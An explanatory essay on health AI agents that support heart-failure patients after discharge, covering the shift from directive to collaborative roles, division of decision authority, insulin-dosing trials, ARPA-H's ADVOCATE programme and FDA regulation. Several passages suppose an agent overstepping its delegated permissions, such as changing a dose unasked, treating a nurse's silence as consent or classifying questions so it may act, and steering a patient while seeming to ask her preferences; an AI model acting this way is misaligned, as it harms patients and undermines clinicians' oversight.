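# Moving a Health AI Agent from Directing to Collaborating as a Patient Recovers

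## The recovery support agent and the proposal to change its role

A recovery support agent is an AI system that keeps in touch with a patient for weeks or months after a hospital stay. It stores and uses earlier exchanges, and it can start a conversation or act without the patient asking. In *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that such an agent should change its role as the patient recovers, giving firm instructions in the first weeks and planning jointly with the patient later. They develop the idea most fully for heart failure, a condition that ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, now targets through its ADVOCATE programme.

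Joan Pruitt, an invented example, is 72 and lives alone. She goes home on a Friday after six days in hospital with heart failure, carrying a bag of new medicines, a four-page discharge plan and a phone with a support agent on it. Her daughter lives an hour away. A cardiologist and a heart failure nurse at the hospital's clinic remain responsible for her treatment.

### Heart failure and the first weeks at home

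In heart failure, the heart still beats, but a fault in its structure or function keeps it from pumping as well as the body needs, and fluid backs up into the lungs and other tissues. Doctors call this build-up congestion, and *Diuretic Use in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review, lists it among the signs of the condition. Joan feels it as breathlessness and tight shoes, and her bathroom scales can show it as weight gained over a few days. Diuretics, which most patients know as water tablets, make the kidneys shed the extra fluid.

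*Cardiovascular Statistics in the United States, 2026* (Wadhera, Dhruva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.7 million adults in the United States have heart failure, which was the main cause of 1.2 million hospital admissions in 2021. Three quarters of patients admitted with heart failure die within five years. Between 2008 and 2018, fewer patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, died in hospital with heart failure, but their death rate over the three years after discharge hardly changed. Median survival for a woman of 70 to 74 who has been in hospital with heart failure is between 2.4 and 2.9 years, depending on the type of heart failure, compared with 16.5 years for women of that age in general.

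The danger is greatest in the first two or three months after discharge, which cardiologists call the "vulnerable phase". Between July 2021 and June 2024, 19.7% of US heart failure patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, according to data from the federal agency that runs Medicare, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *22 hospitals with the lowest heart failure readmission rates*. Mass General's *What Are We Measuring?* explains that the measure covers a return to any hospital for any reason, so it includes patients readmitted for problems unrelated to their heart, such as a broken hip.

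Other sources report higher readmission rates. *The continuum of prevention and heart failure in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2025 joint statement by two US medical societies, reports that nearly 25% of patients are readmitted within 30 days. *Latent transition analysis of home-based fluid management during the vulnerable phase* (2026) cites rates of up to 25% at 30 days and 40% at 90 days.

Estimates of deaths vary more than estimates of readmissions. *Risk Stratification Tools in Acute Heart Failure* (2025) gives a 10% risk of death and a 30% risk of readmission in the vulnerable phase, while *Trajectories of symptom scores and risk of cardiovascular events* (2026) gives about 15% and 30%. These round numbers come from earlier work, and results for individual groups of patients differ from them. Of the 204 patients in *Prognostic Value of Early Rehospitalization in Heart Failure Patients*,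 27% were readmitted with heart failure within three months and 5% died. *Days Not at Home*, which followed 806 patients of one American academic hospital, counted everything that took people out of their homes, including emergency visits and nursing facility stays. Only 43% were alive and had stayed at home throughout the first 90 days.

Official 30-day death rates are an imperfect fit here because the 30 days are counted from admission, so the rates include people who never went home. An older list by state in Becker's Hospital Review ranges from 10.4% in Massachusetts to 13.3% in Wyoming.

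A fair reading is that about one patient in five is readmitted to hospital within a month and roughly one in three within three months, and that between 5% and 15% die within three months. *Heart failure in the elderly* (2026) estimates that 13.5% of adults with chronic heart failure who are living outside hospital die in a year. Joan may face close to that annual risk in just three months.

*Trajectories of symptom scores* lists several causes of readmission, including short hospital stays, fluid that treatment had not fully cleared by discharge, medicines not taken as prescribed, and underlying causes that nobody finished investigating. It adds that mild or intermittent symptoms are easy to overlook but still predict another admission. This matters for any plan to relax an agent's supervision, because a patient like Joan may feel well in her second week, and look well to her daughter, while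 her risk is still high.

Each day she weighs herself, takes her medicines, monitors her fluids and notes any swelling or breathlessness. She also has to get to her follow-up appointments. Lin and colleagues stress that small lapses in these tasks can lead quickly to decompensation, the relapse into congestion that puts people back in hospital. Printed instructions and reminder apps already cover each task separately, but according to the paper, they have no way to connect a missed dose on Tuesday with a rising weight on Thursday and with the goals of the discharge plan.

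Joan's treatment plan may itself need to change. Among patients newly diagnosed in hospital with the form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly, 82% were eligible for a recommended four-drug combination, and only 15.3% left with a prescription for all four, according to Wadhera and colleagues. Clinicians should therefore be adding and adjusting medicines in the months after discharge. If Joan's plan is out of date, an agent that helps her follow it perfectly does her limited good.

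### The two roles

In the directive role, the agent tells the patient what to do next under an existing care plan and checks that she has done it. On Joan's third morning at home, it might send this message: "Please weigh yourself now, before breakfast, and enter the number. Then take your water tablet. The next check is at nine o'clock." The message is meant to leave her nothing to decide, because she is tired, the tablets are new to her, and the order of the tasks matters.

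In the collaborative role, the agent reviews information and options with the patient, who chooses goals and steps within the care plan. By week ten, the message might read: "Your weight has stayed in range for a month. You took the water tablet late on the last two choir days. Your plan allows you to take it any time before two o'clock. Would another time suit you better on those days, or would you rather keep the current one?"

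Both messages follow the same care plan. Joan cannot decide in week ten to double her dose, and the agent cannot offer her that option. The rules for monitoring and escalation (passing a case to a human clinician) also apply in both roles. If her weight jumps past its limit on a choir day, the nurse hears about it regardless of what Joan and the agent had planned.

How firmly the agent speaks is also separate from its permissions, the actions it may take without asking anyone. A gently worded agent might be free to message the clinic or book appointments, while a blunt one might only be able to send reminders.

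### Patient autonomy and clinical authority

"Autonomy" covers at least three things in discussions of health care, and a change of role affects them differently.

One is the right to decide. Joan may refuse a tablet, ignore the agent or switch it off, and she has that right just as fully on day 1 at home as on day 90. Lin and colleagues extend the idea to her data, which she may want to withdraw or delete even though the agent then has less information to use.

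Autonomy can also mean the sense of acting by choice. Joan might do everything in her plan and feel either that she is being ordered about in her own kitchen or that she is choosing to do it.

Patients also need to learn to manage without being told. They have to know what a gain in weight means, remember their tablets, and recognise when to ring the nurse. People acquire this skill at different speeds.

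An agent can easily support one of the three without supporting the others. Daily instructions can leave Joan's rights intact but weaken her sense of choice and give her no chance to learn. An agent that offers no guidance in her first week respects her right to decide but leaves her with decisions she does not yet know how to make. A record of tablets taken on time would not reveal either problem, so Lin and colleagues want evaluators to combine data on behaviour with repeated measures of perceived competence, trust and autonomy.

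Clinical authority is the clinician's responsibility for treatment decisions, with the power to set, change and stop what the agent does to carry them out. Joan's cardiologist diagnoses her heart condition, chooses the drugs and doses, sets the body weight at which someone must act, and answers for the result. Doctors describe their role similarly. For *Why Do They Need to Check Me?*, Grünloh, Myreteg and colleagues (2018) interviewed twelve physicians in Sweden about a service that let patients read their medical records online. The physicians saw themselves as taking responsibility, determining the treatment options and deserving the patient's trust. Some held that the doctor must have the final say on treatment.

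The study is useful mainly as a warning, since twelve interviews about online records cannot settle how much authority clinicians ought to have over an AI agent. The physicians said they favoured patient participation, yet the researchers found little of it in their descriptions of daily practice. One physician spoke of getting the patient "on board", which the researchers read as getting the patient into the doctor's boat. An agent could easily do the same by asking Joan for her preferences in a friendly tone and then steering her to the answer it would have given anyway.

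### The framework of Lin and colleagues

Researchers at Columbia University developed the framework to describe what an agent needs to support someone over months. They drew on about 40 earlier studies of clinical care, personal health tracking and human–computer interaction, and refined the framework through discussion within their team. They criticise most existing health agents for treating each exchange as an isolated query. Even systems with a memory tend to store and summarise old conversations without linking them to what the patient is trying to achieve.

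They arrange the requirements in four layers. Coherence is a stable, structured account of the patient's history, including the reasoning behind earlier decisions and who is responsible for what. Continuity means following up on unfinished matters and connecting the current task to the long-term goal. Adaptation means adjusting to change, which includes revising the agent's own earlier assumptions about the patient. Agency, the layer that matters most here, concerns who takes the initiative and who decides.

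Agency in turn has four dimensions:

- Negotiation: the patient can question, adjust or override the agent's guidance, and the agent's later behaviour reflects it.
- Transparency: the agent shows its reasons and its uncertainty, so that the patient can judge how far to rely on it.
- Emancipation: the agent offers explanations and hints, and intervenes less as the patient's competence grows.
- Proactivity: the agent starts a check-in or an action when it detects a risk or a missed follow-up, within the patient's preferences and the safeguards.

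Each dimension comes with a suggested test. For emancipation, the test is whether the patient relies less on the agent over time, for instance by needing fewer prompts, while her outcomes hold steady or improve. The test must include outcomes because an agent can send fewer prompts even when the patient still needs them.

According to Lin and colleagues, earlier research mostly treated control as a single exchange in which the system suggests something and the user accepts or overrides it. They want designers to consider how control builds up over months. An instruction that is harmless on one morning may do harm if the user has received one every morning for ninety days.

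The paper applies the framework to endometriosis, heart failure and mental health support. In the heart failure case, the agent checks in often after discharge and raises alerts to prevent instability. During this period it "may assume a more directive role" to reinforce adherence and guard against risk. Once the patient stabilises, routine check-ins become less frequent, though the agent still flags important changes. Over time it moves towards planning with the patient, reviewing trends in symptoms and adherence, pointing out which habits are helping, and suggesting when a call to the clinician may be worthwhile. Patient, agent and clinician negotiate the balance between direction and collaboration. The stated aim is to support informed decisions without undermining clinical authority or patient autonomy.

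Lin and colleagues label both the early direction and the later planning as proactivity, so their agent still starts conversations after it becomes collaborative, but about different things. They also want to build up the patient's capacity "without withdrawing necessary safeguards". Elsewhere in the paper, they reject the idea of a straight line towards full independence, because people's circumstances and conditions change. If Joan relapsed in month five, a return to instructions would be part of the design.

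The passage also gives no date for the change, no test that Joan must pass, and no procedure for asking her or her cardiologist. It combines two different reasons for the agent to step back. The heart failure case relaxes the check-ins when the patient is clinically stable, while the emancipation dimension reduces help when she is competent. Joan could easily be one without the other. For example, her weight might hold steady for a month because the agent reminds her every morning.

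The larger limitation is that this is a perspective paper. Lin and colleagues did not build an agent, enrol patients, or generate or analyse any datasets for it. Their case studies are worked illustrations of what an agent could do. The proposal is plausible and addresses a real problem, but the paper provides no evidence that moving from direction to collaboration keeps patients safer or makes them more independent.

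### The older medical idea

The idea that a doctor's manner should follow the patient's condition dates to 1956, when the American psychiatrists Szasz and Hollender described three models of how doctors and patients can interact in *The Basic Models Of The Doctor Patient Relationship*. *The Doctor-Patient Relationship and Its Historical Context*, which they wrote with Knoff two years later, reprints a table comparing the models.

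| Model | What the doctor does | What the patient does | Typical use | Everyday parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity–passivity | Does something to the patient | Receives, unable to respond | Anaesthesia, coma, acute trauma | Parent and infant |
| Guidance–cooperation | Tells the patient what to do | Cooperates and obeys | Acute infections | Parent and adolescent child |
| Mutual participation | Helps the patient to help himself | Uses expert help as a partner | Most chronic illnesses | Adult and adult |

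The directive role is close to guidance–cooperation, and the collaborative role is close to mutual participation. Lin and colleagues in effect propose that the same agent should move from the first to the second during one illness.

The fit is imperfect, though, because heart failure is a chronic illness. Szasz and colleagues thought guidance–cooperation was feasible for chronic illness but not desirable, since these patients could rarely be completely cured and doctors needed them as collaborators. On that view, Joan should be a partner from the day she goes home. The case for directing her first depends on treating the weeks after discharge as an acute episode within a chronic disease, which the readmission figures support reasonably well.

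The parallel with parent and child raises a more serious worry. In a later set of models by Emanuel and Emanuel, which Grünloh and colleagues summarise, the doctor may act as a guardian who determines what is best for the patient, but today only an emergency justifies this. Joan is not in an emergency in week two. The best reply is that a directive agent helps her carry out a plan she has accepted, rather than choosing her treatment. But that reply depends on how far she accepted the plan, and handing it to her while she is getting ready to leave hospital is weak evidence that she did.

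The other part of the background is shared decision-making, in which the clinician sets out the options with their benefits and risks, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together. *Involvement of ICU families in decisions* dates the move away from paternalism to the 1970s and gives two reasons for it. First, studies had found that doctors treated similar populations very differently, partly because of their own training and values, which made it harder to believe that the doctor knew best. Second, when several treatments exist, the best trade-off between benefits and risks depends largely on how the patient weighs them, so a doctor cannot determine it alone.

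This does not leave every question to the patient. Grünloh and colleagues borrow Deber's distinction between problem solving, the search for a solution, and decision making, the choice among alternatives. Problem solving usually requires medical knowledge, while decision making often depends on what a person values. In one study they cite, patients wanted far more say in decisions that affected how they lived but needed no medical knowledge. Joan's cardiologist works out how much diuretic she needs, and Joan decides whether to take it before or after choir practice, within the hours the plan allows.

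The line is less clear than it looks, because someone has to choose the alternatives. Grünloh and colleagues argue that when physicians settle on "equivalent" options without any dialogue, a patient who picks one of them has not really taken part in the decision. The same applies to a menu on a phone. Joan is troubled that her tablets keep her from leaving the house, so she has very little control if the agent only ever asks what time she would like to take them.

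### Two opposite errors

An agent that changes its role can go wrong by giving too much direction for too long. Lin and colleagues expect that persistent direction would gradually erode the patient's autonomy and encourage dependence, and that it could undermine the patient's confidence. Suppose Joan still gets the breakfast message in month six. She obeys it, and her record is excellent. Then she visits her sister for a week, leaves her phone in a drawer, and doesn't weigh herself once, because she has always relied on the message to prompt her.

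The agent can also defer too much, too early. According to Lin and colleagues, persistent deference may overburden people when they are vulnerable or tired, and it can leave risks unaddressed. For example, the agent asks Joan on her fourth day at home how she would like to approach her fluid goals, and she says she will think about it. She is sleeping badly, which she attributes to being back in her own bed. By the weekend she is propped on three pillows to breathe, and she is on her way back to hospital even though nobody has overruled her.

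Deferring to the patient too early can harm her within days and lead to a readmission, which US hospitals must count. Directing her for too long causes harm more slowly, and much of it falls outside the 30 days that the official measure covers. A hospital that judges its agent by readmissions alone will therefore notice when the agent defers too early, but it has much less reason to notice that Joan, in month six, still waits for her phone to tell her to step on the scales.

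## Deciding what the agent may do and on whose authority

The agent needs separate settings for how firmly it directs Joan and how much it does on its own initiative. A designer who wants to avoid both errors might combine the two in one dial, so that as Joan gets better the agent moves from giving orders and doing nothing by itself to chatting, suggesting and acting on its own initiative.

How firmly the agent speaks should depend on how ill and tired the patient is and how new the tasks are to her. This can change from one day to the next, and Joan can correct a mistake by telling the agent to stop nagging. The agent's permission to take a particular action should depend on how reliably it has performed that action and whether a clinician has delegated it. Permission should change rarely, and each change should have a name and date attached.

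Suppose the agent tells Joan in week ten, "I've nudged your water tablets up a little, I hope that's all right." The tone is gentle, but the agent has used its power to change her dose, which could put her in hospital. It wouldn't need that power to tell her bluntly, "Weigh yourself now."

If a single setting controlled both how firmly the agent directs Joan and what it may do, a good recovery would widen the agent's powers. But Joan's steady weight in week ten has no bearing on whether software can choose a diuretic dose. In a relapse, the agent should become firmer, but the same setting would also remove its power to book her an urgent appointment when she needs one.

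*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude for agents that manage chronic disease, lets an agent's autonomy grow with its track record. Autonomy should depend on track record, but only on the record for the same kind of action, because a cardiologist cannot judge an agent's dosing from a thousand well-timed reminders. Even a reliable agent still needs the person responsible for Joan's treatment to delegate authority to it. The proposal would send decisions about patients with an active acute problem to a clinician, however confident the agent is. The agent's permission to change Joan's treatment can therefore narrow if she gets worse, but it should not widen just because she gets better.

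The separation also has a limit, because if the agent tells Joan to take two tablets and she takes them, the effect is the same as if it had dispensed them. Permission therefore has to cover what the agent may advise, leaving only how it delivers the advice as a matter of manner. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, leans toward the same view in a discussion paper of August 2026. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency notes that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For example, "Many people in your position find that a second tablet helps" is still dosing advice.

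### Sorting the decisions

Before anyone can set the agent's permissions, the clinic and the patient need to know who has authority over each decision. Some decisions stay with the clinician, the clinician can delegate others to the agent under a written protocol, and the rest belong to the patient.

The sorting starts with a list of single actions. "Managing medication" is too broad to sort, since it includes choosing a drug, changing its dose, picking the hour to take it and renewing the prescription. Singh and colleagues' distinction between clinical and operational actions is a useful first division. Clinical actions, such as raising a dose, act on the patient's body, while operational actions, such as booking a visit or sending a refill reminder, affect whether the clinical ones happen. Operational actions are usually easier to hand over.

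The next step is to apply Deber's distinction by asking whether the decision about each action depends on medical knowledge or on what the patient values.

For each medical decision, the clinician then asks whether she could write a rule for it in advance. She can reasonably delegate the decision if the rule needs only facts that Joan can measure or report reliably at home, each step is small, and a mistake would show up before it did serious harm. If the cardiologist would want to examine Joan, see a blood test, or weigh the effects on her heart against those on her kidneys, the decision stays with the cardiologist.

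A delegated decision needs a protocol that states what triggers the action, what the agent may do and up to what limit, what stops it, who is told each time, and when the permission expires. The expiry is easy to forget, but it matters because a rule that suited Joan's discharge medicines may be wrong by week six.

Some decisions won't be on anyone's list. A sensible default is to send unlisted questions about treatment to the clinician and those about Joan's daily life to Joan. The clinic has to prevent the agent from classifying each new question in whichever way lets it act.

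The table below illustrates what Joan's clinic might fill in. A patient with failing kidneys, for example, would need a different one.

| Decision | Who decides | What the agent may do unasked | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretic dose | The cardiologist, who may delegate one small, capped change in writing | Remind Joan of the current dose; apply the written change, if there is one | Any other change, and any need to repeat the delegated one |
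| New drug | The cardiologist prescribes; Joan may refuse | Explain a drug once the cardiologist has prescribed it; record side effects | New symptoms, requests for a drug, a refusal |
| Weighing time | Joan, as long as she weighs herself before breakfast | Move the reminder | More missed readings than the plan allows |
| Exercise | Joan, within the cardiologist's limits | Suggest activities; keep a log | Chest pain, dizziness, unusual breathlessness |
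| Diet | Joan chooses her meals; the clinician sets any salt or fluid limit | Suggest recipes; keep a running total of fluids | A wish to relax the limit; loss of appetite |
| Whom to tell | Joan | Send her daughter whatever Joan has agreed to share | Safety alerts, which go to the nurse as Joan agreed at the start |

Most rows mix two kinds of authority, so "who is in charge of diet?" has no good answer until someone separates them. Clinics will argue about the diuretic row in particular, and some would reserve it entirely to the cardiologist. The last row can cause trouble at home, because Joan's daughter may be worried and well-meaning, but that doesn't entitle her to see her mother's weight chart.

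### The insulin trial

The clearest early case of an agent directing patients under a clinician's protocol comes from diabetes. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at four Stanford clinics with 32 adults who had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Finding the right dose takes a series of small changes, called titration, which usually happen at clinic visits three to six months apart.

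Sixteen patients received a smart speaker with a voice agent. Each patient's clinician first chose a protocol on a web portal, setting the starting dose, the target range for blood sugar before breakfast and the instructions for changing the dose. In a daily conversation of about two minutes, the patient told the agent how much insulin they had taken and what their blood sugar was, and the agent replied with the next dose, based on fixed rules drawn from professional guidelines. For the other sixteen patients, clinicians adjusted the insulin in the usual way, and the smart speaker only reminded the patients to fill in a daily log.

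Half of the patients with the agent reached their optimal insulin dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it during the 56-day trial. Patients with the agent took their insulin as instructed 83% of the time, compared with 50% in usual care. At eight weeks, 13 patients with the agent had their blood sugar under control, compared with four in usual care. The agent changed the dose an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. Nayak and colleagues credit the faster control mainly to these frequent changes and to patients following the protocol.

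The safety data are reassuring but limited. Patients with the agent had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar, and each time the agent lowered the dose without a clinician stepping in. The usual-care group had 10 episodes, and neither group had a severe one. Clinicians still used their authority to adjust the protocol for four of the 16 patients, once each. Distress about diabetes fell among the patients the agent directed every day and rose in the usual-care group, so daily instruction did not obviously distress patients over the eight weeks.

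This was a small trial, though, and everyone in it knew who had the agent. The researchers screened 330 people and enrolled 32, whose average age was 55. Adherence came from logged data, so the 50% figure for usual care may leave out insulin that patients took but didn't record. Patients in usual care averaged only 1.3 visits, so the trial compares frequent adjustment with rare adjustment. A nurse who telephoned every morning might have done as well as the agent.

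The result also transfers imperfectly to Joan. Patients can measure their blood sugar before breakfast at home, and it responds to the insulin dose, but heart failure has no equally convenient measure. For the form in which the heart pumps weakly, Singh and colleagues find no clear numerical range that counts as "controlled", and they define the goal as taking the full set of recommended drugs at target doses. Joan's weight is a rougher guide, since she can also gain a kilo by eating properly again. The trial's agent gave instructions throughout, so the trial provides no evidence about moving from directing to collaborating.

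UpDoc, a commercial app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, has since followed the same pattern. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment algorithm, the blood sugar targets and the safety rules, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. A language model handles the conversation, while a locked, rule-based algorithm does the dosing, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June, called the app the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models, and reported initial deployments at four health systems.

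The clearance is weaker evidence than it sounds. Under the 510(k) route, a maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, here an older insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The FDA's summary lists "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". UpDoc submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. These are useful, but they do not measure anyone's health.

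### ADVOCATE and its agents for heart failure

ADVOCATE tries to extend this kind of delegation to heart failure and to take it further. ARPA-H wants an FDA-authorised agent that is available day and night, provides some care autonomously and brings in the clinical team when needed. The agency argues that this would improve access to care, because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist and heart failure drugs need repeated adjustment over months. It has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. It estimates that the programme, if it works, would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone, though that saving is only a hope at this stage.

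Three companies are building the patient-facing agents. Atman Health is developing a voice-first agent on top of a clinical decision engine. Tempus AI is extending Olivia, its existing health app for patients, with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when the data change meaningfully. UpDoc is building a heart failure agent in which a rules system written by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols. Other teams are building an AI supervisor for these agents and preparing health systems to try them.

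The companies must submit a package for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. According to Hodson (2026) in the trade publication DAIC, Atman plans to hold early talks with the FDA in the first year, apply at month 12 to use the unapproved device in a clinical study, and make a "De Novo" submission by month 24. De Novo is the route for a new kind of device with no equivalent on the market. Before that submission, Atman plans a study at one centre in "shadow mode", where the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. Hodson says the whole programme will last 39 months, while ARPA-H says four years. Atman announced its award in September 2026, so it should make its submission around autumn 2028, and patients like Joan would then have to wait for the FDA's decision.

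ARPA-H wants agents to do much more than the insulin agent does. On its programme page, *ADVOCATE*, the agency describes agents that clinicians and patients can trust "to autonomously adjust changes in appointments, medications, diet, and exercise". That list cuts across the categories in the table above. Adjusting medication autonomously means acting without a clinician, but adjusting diet autonomously might mean acting without a clinician or without Joan, and the difference matters a great deal to her. ARPA-H has said much more about how authority is divided between the agent and the cardiologist than between the agent and the patient.

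### Keeping the agent within its permissions

A table of limits does not stop a language model from giving advice it should not give, so developers have tried several ways of building the limits into the software.

Atman's language model reads medical records and communicates with patients by telephone and chat. Clinical decisions come from a separate rules engine that always gives the same answer for the same facts. According to Hodson, the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses and over 100 pathways for assessing symptoms. It checks for reasons not to use a drug before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, says the reason for this caution is that one wrong adjustment to heart failure treatment can send a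 patient to the emergency department with high potassium, a kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

UpDoc's design for heart failure seems to divide the work a little differently. Atman's rules generate the decision, while UpDoc's rules check each proposed action before it can go ahead. This allows more flexible proposals, but the rules then have to catch every bad one. ARPA-H describes no such division for Tempus.

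Either version suits the delegated decisions well, because a cardiologist can read the rules before she signs them. The weak point is the conversation that supplies the facts. If Joan says she has been "a bit puffed, but it's the stairs" and the language model records no breathlessness, the engine will apply a correct rule to a false fact, and its audit trail will show no error. The model's replies can also have clinical effects without involving any rule about drugs. For example, if it answers "that sounds quite normal", Joan may not ring the nurse.

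**Google's g-AMIE gives patients no individual advice until a physician authorises it.** In this stricter design, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the agent interviews patients about their symptoms but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to them. A second AI component checks every reply for such advice and, if it finds any, can try up to three times to rewrite the reply. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews and edits both, then either authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly.

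The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario by text three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had produced them, and another group of independent physicians rated the results.

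Raters judged that g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of scenarios, about the same as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and better than the physicians (71.7%). Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewing physicians accepted its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues warn that they probably underestimated the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working.

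A physician's signature settles who is accountable for an agent's advice, but the g-AMIE study gives little reason to think that it reliably makes the advice better. The physicians' edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Independent raters approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. The reviewing physicians found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

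It was also not always clear what counted as "individual advice". When three raters labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AI conversations, they agreed 80% of the time. In one scenario, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is the kind of remark Joan's agent would make every day. Raters did not count g-AMIE's remark as definite advice.

The design therefore fits decisions that a clinician has reserved, such as starting a new drug. It would not work for Joan's morning routine unless the clinic treated "take your water tablet" as a repetition of advice that the cardiologist had already signed. Asking for a new signature each time would overwhelm the nurse. Vedadi and colleagues mention one service that comes close to this design. At the French company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from its chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes,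 so the agent's usefulness depends on how many doctors are on duty.

**Routing by risk and confidence.** Singh and colleagues sort each proposed action as it arises. The agent acts alone on an operational task, such as scheduling a visit, if the risk is low, its confidence is high, and the patient resembles those in its training data. At the other extreme, a new drug or an unusual patient goes to a clinician, who must decide before anything is done. The check for unusual patients is separate from the confidence score because the agent can be highly confident but wrong about a kind of patient missing from its training data.

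In a riskier arrangement between these, the agent recommends a routine increase in medication to the clinician and goes ahead with it if the clinician doesn't answer within a set time.

The agent might propose a higher diuretic dose for Joan at six on a Friday evening, after the nurse has gone home, with a four-hour limit for a response. At ten o'clock, the software would treat the nurse's silence as consent, though she might never have seen the message. Joan's cardiologist would still be responsible for the decision, even though no clinician had made it. Under this rule, the agent does more alone in busier clinics, so staff shortages expand what it is permitted to do.

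Waiting for an answer can also harm patients, because clinicians often leave treatment unchanged when they should step it up. But if the cardiologist does not reply, it is better for the agent to keep the current dose and contact a second clinician than to raise the dose without an answer. If she is willing to let the agent raise the dose without hearing from her, she can say so beforehand in a protocol with a maximum dose and a stopping rule, as the clinicians in the insulin trial did. Singh and colleagues compared ways of training an agent on simulated patients with high blood pressure and diabetes, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when a real nurse does not reply.

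All of these designs mainly protect the clinician's decisions. A rules engine that would never change Joan's dose without authority could still change when she weighs herself, copy her daughter into a message or keep pressing her about salt. Singh and colleagues come closest to protecting Joan's own decisions, since their system enforces consent, permitted hours and limits on how often the agent may contact someone as hard rules that the agent cannot trade off against other goals. Joan's other choices could be protected in the same way. For example, the software could refuse to send her weight to her daughter without consent on file, even if the language model concluded that sending it would help.

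### Device regulation and a change of role

In the United States, much depends on whether the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including some that help clinicians make decisions. That exclusion depends partly on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance the FDA reissued in January 2026, confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. Programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle are also exempt, but only if they are unrelated to treating a disease. The rules almost certainly cover an agent that tells Joan what to do about a rising weight, but may not cover one that only books her appointments.

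State rules on who may practise medicine add another constraint. The law firm McGuireWoods expects them to help keep clinical AI in a supporting role, whatever the FDA clears.

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 gives the best view of where the agency may go next. The agency would assess the risk of a generative AI function on two scales, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The first runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting autonomously. The second measures how much harm would result from relying on a wrong output. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on adjusting insulin ranks high for consequences in the FDA's examples, even though it is "just information". Advice on Joan's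 diuretic would presumably rank high too.

Two of the FDA's questions apply to an agent that changes its role. The agency is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. It also asks how to handle conversations that begin with general information and become more directive, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. A planned move from directing to collaborating goes the other way over months, but any conversation in week ten could still become directive. A maker who describes the later role as "only supportive" should not count on lighter treatment, because helping Joan choose between two times to take a tablet is still specific, personal and about action.

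None of this is binding yet, because the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, according to the FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that there were hundreds of them. The agency has put draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Covington is less hopeful about the pace, noting that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later.

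The requirements for changing the agent's role after approval depend on what changes. If the maker submits both roles from the start, Joan's move from one to the other is the device working as the FDA reviewed it, provided the tests covered both roles and the transition between them. The same should hold when a clinician adjusts one patient's settings within the authorised range, which is what UpDoc's web portal is for.

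Changing the product itself is harder. A US maker can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", a list of future modifications that it may make without a new submission. UpDoc's plan covers new languages, a different screen layout, other ways of entering data, adjusted default values and some extra insulin-dosing features. Every change must keep the dosing logic rule-based and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. By that standard, a maker could probably soften the agent's wording under such a plan. Letting an insulin app decide about diuretics, or replacing the rules with a language model's judgement, would need a new submission. Hall Render adds that makers may struggle to specify changes to generative AI in advance.

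Some changes will come from outside the clinic, because many agents run on a language model that another company owns and updates. An update could make Joan's agent pushier or more permissive without anyone at the clinic choosing that. The FDA asks in its paper how device makers should detect such changes. One option it raises is to repeat the original tests after each change and compare the results.

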